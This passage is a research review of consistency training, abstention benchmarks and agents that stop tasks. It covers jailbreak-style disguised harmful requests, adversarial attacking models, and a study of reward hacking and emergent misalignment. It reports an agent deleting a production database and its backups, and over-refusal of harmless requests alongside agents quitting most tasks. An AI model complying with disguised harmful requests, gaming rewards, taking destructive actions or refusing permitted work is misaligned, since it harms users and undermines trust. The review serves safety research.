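Outside researchers can steer only models whose weights they have, so the evidence for GPT-4o comes from its token probabilities and from changes to the prompt. The largest model steered in these studies has 27 billion parameters. Most of the questions were short, and in the four-phase study each answer was a single digit. For Qwen3-4B, steering had nearly the same effects with and without a reasoning stage, which suggests that the results may extend to models that reason before answering. But uncertainty can arise at many points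 in a long answer, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether adding a vector would work the same way there.

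## Training a model to respond the same way to equivalent prompts

Unlike thresholds and steering, consistency training changes a model's weights. It trains the model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain version. Its two main targets are sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In both cases, the model often responds well to the plain prompt, but added text that should make no difference changes the response.

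In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If $g$ is a change to the prompt that should not affect the response, and $f(x)$ is the model's response to prompt $x$, then $f(g(x))$ should equal $f(x)$. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right response. But a model that refuses everything also passes, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency loss with a loss based on correct answers or rewards.

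### Matching outputs and matching activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Both methods pair a plain prompt $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}$. For sycophancy, the plain prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the altered one adds that the user prefers a particular wrong option. For harmful requests, the plain prompt asks directly and the altered one disguises the request. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

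Output matching, which Chua and colleagues had introduced as bias-augmented consistency training, first has the model answer each plain prompt. This answer $y$ becomes the target. Fine-tuning then makes the same answer more probable after the altered prompt, by minimising

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A target token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to this loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1. The target itself stays fixed throughout.

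Activation matching, the paper's own method, uses no answers. It compares the model's activations on the two prompts and minimises

$$L_{\text{activation}} = \underset{t,\,l}{\text{mean}}\;\bigl\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \bigr\|^2$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The second term is fixed, so training moves the activations for the altered prompt towards those for the plain one and never the reverse. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training was less stable when it covered all positions. If an alteration adds text at the end, the shared part can shrink to a single end marker.

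Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea on the small model Gemma 2 2B by replacing its activations on altered prompts with its activations on plain ones. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with activation matching later raised it to 64%, less than half as large a gain.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained separate versions of each model against the two failures. The table gives results for the two largest models. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain disguised harmful requests, while XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

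| Model and training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 67.8% | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Output matching | 79.5% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation matching | 80.1% | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 86.0% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
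| Output matching | 89.2% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 86.7% | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy, although Gemini had little room to improve and its gain from activation matching is within the margin of error. Output matching worked much better against disguised harmful requests, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 2%.

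The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen to look suspicious, so that quarter is not an estimate for ordinary users. Part of the loss also comes from how Irpan and colleagues picked the final model, since other training settings gave weaker protection but fewer wrong refusals. Applying both methods to Gemini together gave nearly the same results as output matching alone.

### Why the targets come from the model itself

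A developer could instead fine-tune on stored good answers that people or older models wrote. Irpan and colleagues identify two ways such answers become stale. If the developer changes its rules on what the model should answer, the stored answers teach the old rules. If the answers come from a weaker model, training on them can lower the new model's quality. Consistency training uses the model itself to generate the targets just before it is trained on them.

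The evidence that fresh targets protect ability is mixed. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trained model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With fresh targets, it fell only to 89.1%. For harmful requests, they used older answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. The resulting model complied with more of the ClearHarm requests than the one trained on fresh targets (11.2% against 2.9%), but it also answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (87.5% against 73.1%). Answers only one generation old may be too recent to do much damage.

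Fresh targets solve the problem of changed rules only if the model already follows the new rules on plain prompts. Otherwise, the targets repeat the old behavior.

### The on-policy version

Output matching trains a model on answers that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages a model to memorise the surface of the training examples. Their version uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the altered prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the plain prompt and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been. The training signal for each token is

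$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student starts to comply with a disguised request, using a token to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.005. Then $\delta_t$ is $\ln 100$, about 4.6, and training makes the token less probable. If both copies give it 0.5, the difference is zero. The student writes new answers at every step, so the signal always concerns the mistakes it makes at that point.

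Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, each with a disguised version, and tested them on 100 other requests. Before this training, the models complied with 32% to 38% of test prompts disguised in the same style. Both output matching and the on-policy version reduced this to 4% or less. In a harder test, they trained a separate attacking model against each model version and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any attempt succeeds. The other columns show scores on graduate science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and following instructions exactly (IFEval).

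| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Output matching | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Output matching | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
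| Output matching | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

(The paper gives conflicting figures for output matching under this attack. Those above come from its full table of results.)

The on-policy version was the safer method on both Qwen models and usually preserved more ability, but the losses were larger than "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics, and all three models became worse at following instructions. After output matching, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on a four-option test, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It had presumably stopped giving usable answers to most questions, so its perfect record against attacks is weak evidence of safety.

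That collapse may be due to the training set-up rather than to output matching itself. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) added 100 harmless prompts to the training data, with a loss that keeps the model's behavior on them unchanged. With these prompts included, output matching changed gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score by only a few points. However, MMLU doesn't measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

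The on-policy version also reduced sycophancy. On average, the three models in that test chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time without training, 11.2% after output matching and 8.1% after on-policy training. The models would make some of these errors anyway. The share attributable to the user's statement fell from 6–13% to 1–4%.

On-policy training takes longer because the student has to generate new answers throughout training. For harmful requests, it took about 16 hours for the three models, compared with about 20 minutes for output matching, though the hardware was partly different.

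### Alterations that were not in the training data

Irpan and colleagues tested their models on disguises from training and on new ones, but they don't report the results separately, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to new disguises. Han and colleagues' attacking model produced new wordings, but it started from examples in the same style as the training prompts. Its failures are good evidence of protection against new versions of a known kind of disguise, but weaker evidence of protection against other kinds.

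Shah and colleagues ran a similar attack on five reasoning models after training each on about 100 pairs. Activation matching brought the attacker's success close to zero on three of them. It held up better than output matching on most of the models, and the two were about equal on gpt-oss-20b. This reverses the 2025 ranking, possibly because output matching has to reproduce a long stretch of reasoning as well as the answer, while activation matching compares only about six tokens just before the model starts to write. Nobody has compared activation matching directly with the on-policy version. Shah and colleagues also used a lower cut-off than Han and colleagues for counting an answer as harmful, so the two papers' figures can't be used to tell which method works better.

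The clearest test on new alterations uses hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with four methods: output matching, activation matching, attention-pattern matching, and rewarding a model for giving the hinted answer as often with the hint as without it. All four made the models follow the trained type of hint less, but had a weaker effect on five other types, such as a misleading earlier answer in the conversation. For Llama, output matching made the model follow these other hints only 0.05 percentage points less often.

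The position of the hint also mattered. The training prompts always had the hint before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end, activation matching and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence. Training output matching with hints in four positions made it reduce the influence of hints at the end too, but on Llama this halved the reduction for hints at the front.

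### When the plain response is wrong

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models correct hints, which the earlier papers had not done. On questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, a correct hint before the answer options lost about as much influence as a wrong one. The training rewards this, because ignoring every hint minimises all four losses. The hints contained no evidence, so the result doesn't show that the models would also ignore a good argument. But a user who only states the right answer is less likely to correct the model.

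A more serious problem is that the target response may be harmful. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request when asked plainly but refuses a disguised version of it. Training the model to match its response to the plain request would teach it to answer both. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by removing requests that the model did not already refuse. Han and colleagues likewise assume that the teacher behaves well on the plain prompt. Neither paper measures what happens when this assumption fails.

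Africa and Mani (2026) come closest to such a test in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied consistency training. They made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems where the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Activation matching increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output matching increased it by an average of 10.0 points but reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, which is compatible with no consistent effect.

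The same two methods reduced other faults. Reward hacking, gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, fell by 55 points with activation matching and 49 with output matching. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, fell by about 17 points with each method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take much the same form every time and weakens those that vary. They found that reward hacking varied far more than sycophancy.

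They say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic, so the responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This is plausible but incomplete, because copying a default should keep sycophancy at its existing level, and the results show an increase. The plain prompt in the paper's example pair also contains no user opinion for the model to agree with. The increase averaged 19.8 points in base Llama models but was close to zero in the versions trained to be assistants, so it may be rare in deployed chatbots.

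Africa and Mani also measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Any further fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so the effect may not be specific to consistency training. Either way, a developer needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Successful consistency training also reduces the number of errors that can be caught by comparing answers to paraphrases, because it either removes errors that depend on a question's wording or makes them uniform across wordings. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy test, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer with and without the user's statement 84.3% of the time before on-policy training and 89.5% after it, while its accuracy on questions without the statement hardly changed. An agreement threshold chosen before such training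 may therefore let through more errors than intended, and the developer would have to recalibrate it.

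## Benchmarks and training for knowing when not to answer

Consistency training can make a model's answers steadier, but there are some questions a model should not answer. If a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight, a good assistant asks for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models withhold an answer when they should.

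The team, at Meta, chose 17 datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made three more by deleting the background from math and science questions. Together they contain over 35,000 questions that should not get a definite answer, along with ordinary questions for comparison. The reasons for abstaining fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
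- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the problem or text leaves out a fact that the answer requires;
- it is unclear what the user means.

Most of these are faults of the question, so they concern answerability rather than confidence in an answer.

Any response that avoids a definite answer, including a caveat or a partial answer, counts as abstention. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether a response abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it matched human labels 88% of the time, although *TIAR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, puts this at 82.3%. If the judge is as likely to mistake an abstention for an answer as the reverse, an accuracy of 88% shrinks a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models to about 15. The judge could create a false difference only if it erred more often on one model's style, such as the longer answers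 of a reasoning model.

The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. A model that never answered would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked how often abstentions were justified and found that they generally were.

### Size and reasoning training

The 20 models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference on average among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more on math problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

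To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. That figure comes from only two pairs, but other results in the paper support the finding. Successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 mostly abstained more after training on example answers and on human preferences, then less after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and worse at it on one dataset. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

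The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When the judge read the reasoning as well, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but many were on questions the model should have answered.

Later work supports the finding for newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. The paper also reports that they were worse at abstaining, so better answering alone does not explain the gap. They wrote at length on questions where they should have stopped, so the paper's remedy is to reward efficient reasoning.

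Evidence on closed models is narrower. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six frontier models 6,069 images with instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect, and higher reasoning effort lowered abstention. Asking for step-by-step reasoning has a smaller effect than training. In *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), such prompting lowered the abstention accuracy of existing methods by an average of 2.6%. None of these three studies repeats the full AbstentionBench comparison on the closed frontier models of 2026, so the 24% figure may not apply to them.

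### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models guess because right-or-wrong grading rewards it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. If it answers "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses, it should get about 10 of the other 40 right and score about 70, although about 30 of its answers will be wrong. A developer who picks models by these scores will therefore tend to pick guessers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the guesser would score about 40 and the cautious model would still score 60.

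Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented facts. Some of these tests are graded by language models, which may mark a convincing wrong answer as correct, and this rewards guessing even more. Giving a model access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

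Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for invented facts won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They therefore propose that questions in the existing benchmarks state a confidence target and a penalty for wrong answers, much as some human exams announce that wrong answers lose points. A stated target also makes comparisons fairer, because otherwise the best model depends on an arbitrary hidden penalty. A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds the stated target can be best at every target, and they call following this rule behavioral calibration. *BAS* (2026) proposes a similar measure, which adds up a model's score over a range of thresholds.

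An experiment by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, supports the part of the argument about training. In an early phase of their work, they trained three open-weight models with two kinds of reward. One gave 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, while the other penalised errors. On a test that penalised errors, the models trained with the first reward scored 0.13 to 0.45 points lower per question. Part of this gap is expected, because the other versions had trained on the test's scoring rule, but it still shows that the choice of reward can make a large difference.

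The argument applies less to questions like the one about the dog, because Kalai and colleagues leave out errors that depend on information outside the prompt, such as whether a user who asks about phones means landlines. A benchmark with only answerable questions also gives a model no credit for identifying missing information, whatever the penalty for errors.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

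The proposed remedy assumes that models can act on a stated target. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the penalty for an error ranged up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

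The models continued to answer almost everything, however high the penalty, and their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Applying the threshold externally to each model's stated confidence reduced the losses. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But even then, all ten models scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work well. Its calibration error on HLE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, which weakens the paper's claim that models often "know" their uncertainty and fail to act on it.

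These results seem to contradict the four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues, in which GPT-4o abstained more when the prompt set a higher confidence threshold. Several differences in design could explain this. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt, whereas a model given only a penalty has to calculate that a 9-point penalty corresponds to a 90% threshold. They also excluded a model that rarely abstained, and for Gemma they chose the wording that produced the most abstention.

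The studies also measured confidence differently, one by token probabilities and the other by the model's own statement. Kumaran (2026) is titled *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. If that is right, stated confidence is a poor standard for judging whether a model should have answered. But the difference in measurement can't explain why the abstention rate stayed flat, because counting abstentions doesn't require a measure of confidence.

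### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

Whether abstaining earns points seems to matter more. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a confidence score, offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, and lists principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The points exist only in the prompt, and the model's weights stay the same.

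The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Each cell below gives coverage and then selective risk.

| Model | Plain question | Prompt allows "I don't know" | Threshold on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29%, 22.0% | 56%, 32.3% | 56%, 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44.4% | 70%, 32.5% | 71%, 33.0% | 71%, 32.2% |
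| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 45%, 57.1% | 45%, 51.5% |

Llama had the lowest error rate in the table when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but it answered only two questions in a thousand. I-CALM produced much more useful coverage, though about a third of the answers from the two newer models were still wrong.

To check whether the models abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues made them guess after each abstention. The score was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. On this score, I-CALM was on average 28.7% better than a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. Most of that average comes from the old Llama model, on which I-CALM was 78% better. It was 16% better on Gemini and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini.

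Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs. They seem to have used a prompt without the principles, since the first row below matches their results for that prompt. The coverage figures are derived from the other rates they report. The last column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

| Correct, wrong, abstain | Coverage | Selective risk | Best threshold |
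|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 69% | 41.8% | 70% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 75% | 44.5% | 1% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 69% | 42.5% | 99% |
| 1, −1, 40 | 43% | 28.5% | Never answer |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that raising the penalty a hundredfold had practically no effect, although a penalty of 1 led to more abstention than no penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when it should have answered none. The model seems to respond to the reward as a general signal to be more careful rather than use it in a calculation.

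The evidence therefore conflicts less than it first appears, because instructions can make some models more cautious without making them reliably apply the threshold that the instructions imply. A direct test would give the same models the same questions with a threshold in one prompt and the equivalent penalty in another. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran this test. The wording that Kalai and colleagues propose includes both the threshold and the penalty.

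### Training the model or training a filter

If prompts have only a loose effect, a developer can either train the model to abstain or leave it unchanged and train a filter for its answers. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in their main experiment, using the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. At a threshold $\tau$, a correct answer scored $1-\tau$, an error $-\tau$ and an abstention 0. They trained four variants with reinforcement learning, three times each, and tested them at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

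The simpler filter used P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, calibrated on 500 questions. The learned filter, called a selector, was a small addition to the model, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers labeled right or wrong. The table shows coverage and score averaged over the two thresholds, with errors pooled. The reinforcement learning row shows the highest-scoring variant.

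| Method | TriviaQA: coverage, selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage, selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4%, 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1%, 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6%, 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0%, 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2%, 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7%, 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9%, 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5%, 43.0% | −0.012 |

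On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Most of the additional coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the P(True) filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. At 0.65, coverage was about the same, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the P(True) filter.

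On NQ-Open, every method did worse than abstaining on every question. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the filters on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions. The selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were not accurate enough for the thresholds to work.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of answers compared with the prompt alone, but results varied too much between runs to compare the variants conclusively. The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained models. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points in the variant whose reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points in an otherwise identical variant whose reward ignored it.

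The way the method computes its training signal may be one reason. For each question, the model writes eight responses, and training compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If all eight are answers, each reward is $c_i - \tau$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The signal for response $i$ is then

$$A_i = (c_i - \tau) - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i}(c_j - \tau) = c_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i} c_j$$

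If three of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a signal of 5/7 and each wrong one −3/7, whether the penalty for an error is 0.65 or 0.85, so the threshold cancels out. It affects training only on questions where the model already abstains in some of its responses. Terven and colleagues point out this problem but have not shown that it caused the inconsistent results.

Their results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach abstention, because they used only 504 questions per run and one model, with its reasoning mode off. They note that TruthRL, an earlier method with separate rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions, reported gains with different data and grading. The selective risks above are probably too high, because a program counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a reference answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked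 wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so this doesn't give an overall rate of such errors. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after they corrected these labels.

### Stopping the reasoning early

The TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions all have answers. For problems with missing information, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, make use of the doubts that reasoning models write down and then ignore. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that were typical of reasoning about unanswerable problems. One version of their method works as follows:

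1. Run the model on a calibration set of answerable problems.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens, and record the highest value for each problem.
3. Set a threshold that only a small share of these values, such as 5%, exceeds.
4. On a new problem, stop the reasoning as soon as the value exceeds the threshold. The system can then abstain or ask for the missing information.

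This is a conformal method, so it guarantees its limit on wrongly stopped problems only if new answerable problems resemble those in the calibration set. It needs no unanswerable problems for calibration and no access to the model's internals.

Xie and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models on four sets of math problems. The last two columns of the table apply their results to a hypothetical equal mix of answerable and unanswerable problems, assuming the model answers whenever it is not stopped.

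| Problem set | Unanswerable, stopped | Answerable, wrongly stopped | Coverage | Share of answers that go to unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 71% | 5.4% | 62% | 24% |
| UMWP | 49% | 5.5% | 73% | 35% |
| MiP | 73% | 3.2% | 62% | 22% |
| MMLU (math) | 75% | 2.6% | 61% | 20% |

Without early stopping, about half of the answers would go to unanswerable problems, because the models abstained on fewer than 9% of those problems. The actual selective risk would be higher than the figures in the last column, which leave out wrong answers to answerable problems. The method did worst on UMWP because the models' reasoning on it often ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

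Models abstained at most 16% of the time when prompted either to answer only if confident or to criticise unreasonable problems. In AbstentionBench, however, a system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often.

Xie and colleagues compared their phrase-counting method with Liu and colleagues' activation probe. On MiP and MMLU, which differ from the calibration problems, the probe stopped 88% to 98% of unanswerable problems in two 14-billion-parameter models, but it also wrongly stopped 31% to 41% of answerable ones. Phrase counting stopped 76% to 86% of unanswerable problems and wrongly stopped 3% to 6% of answerable ones. It can't catch a model that makes up the missing fact without writing any of the phrases it counts.

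## Agents that can stop a task

An agent is a language model that uses tools. The model proposes an action, such as a payment or a shell command, and software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. Unlike a chatbot, which abstains by leaving a question unanswered, an agent may have to abstain halfway through a task, by stopping, asking the user or handing the decision to someone else. By then it may have done something irreversible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups.

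Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a wrong action, 26% of 30-step tasks contain at least one. Real steps are not independent, because each builds on the output of earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that this makes errors correlated and that a confidence score computed at the last step comes too late. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues for estimating the uncertainty of the whole sequence of steps, not just the final answer.

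### Telling an agent when to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can make agents stop in time. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which a harmless instruction leaves out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

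The study compared three prompts on 12 models (counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without reasoning). The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely, but not if it could safely find out more first.

A language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but models differed widely.

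| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, detailed instructions | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, detailed instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 2.223 | 1.049 | 1.034 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 1.866 | 1.164 | 0.852 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 2.113 | 1.963 | 1.907 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.779 | 0.813 | 0% |

In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. When given the option to quit, the agent noted the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. Only the detailed instructions made it stop and ask which address was right. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the detailed instructions, so they didn't help it.

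#### How helpfulness can hold steady

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks but lost almost no helpfulness, partly because its helpfulness was already low. The average baseline score was 1.0, which in the scoring guide means a small chance that the agent achieved what the user wanted.

Under the guide, an agent also earns credit for explaining why a task can't go ahead and for asking a useful question. Claude's overall score implies that the tasks it quit averaged at least 0.28, even if it scored a perfect 3 on all the others. If it scored the same on the others as in the baseline, the tasks it quit averaged about 1.03, roughly what it had scored by continuing.

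The average loss of 0.03 also combines a loss of about 0.10 for the six proprietary models with a gain of 0.04 for the six open ones, most of which rarely quit. Quitting would presumably cause a larger loss on tasks that a model usually completes well.

#### What the safety score can't distinguish

A run scores 3 for safety if the agent makes no risky tool call, so an agent that quit every task immediately would have a perfect safety score. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of tasks before doing anything and handled the rest as in the baseline, its safety score would have been about 2.45, higher than the 2.22 it achieved. GPT-4o would also have scored higher by quitting at random, with 2.11 instead of 1.87. GPT-5 scored 2.11, higher than the 1.93 it would have scored by quitting at random.

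The comparison with random quitting is somewhat unfair to the real agents, which often had to use some tools before they could find a problem. Random quitting would probably also have reduced helpfulness more than the agents' own choices did. Still, for most of the models, the safety gain alone is not evidence that they quit the right tasks. All 144 tasks were risky and underspecified, so the study did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent quit an ordinary task for no reason.

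Two other features of the design limit the conclusions. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and scored the runs, and was also one of the agents tested, with a baseline safety score of only 0.49. Bonagiri and colleagues report no check of its scores against human ratings. The detailed prompt also warned agents about harm and missing information, and no version gave these warnings without the option to quit, so part of the gain may have come from agents taking more care. GPT-5 quit 12% of tasks, which could have raised its safety score by at most 0.35, even if all of those tasks had scored 0 before. Its score rose by 0.33, so some of the improvement probably came from tasks it didn't quit.

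### Asking the user

If an agent finds two addresses in a note, the most useful response is to ask the user which one is right and then finish the task. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent had to ask for missing details, report that a request was impossible, obtain approval, or do several of these. A language model played the user and supplied the missing facts when asked.

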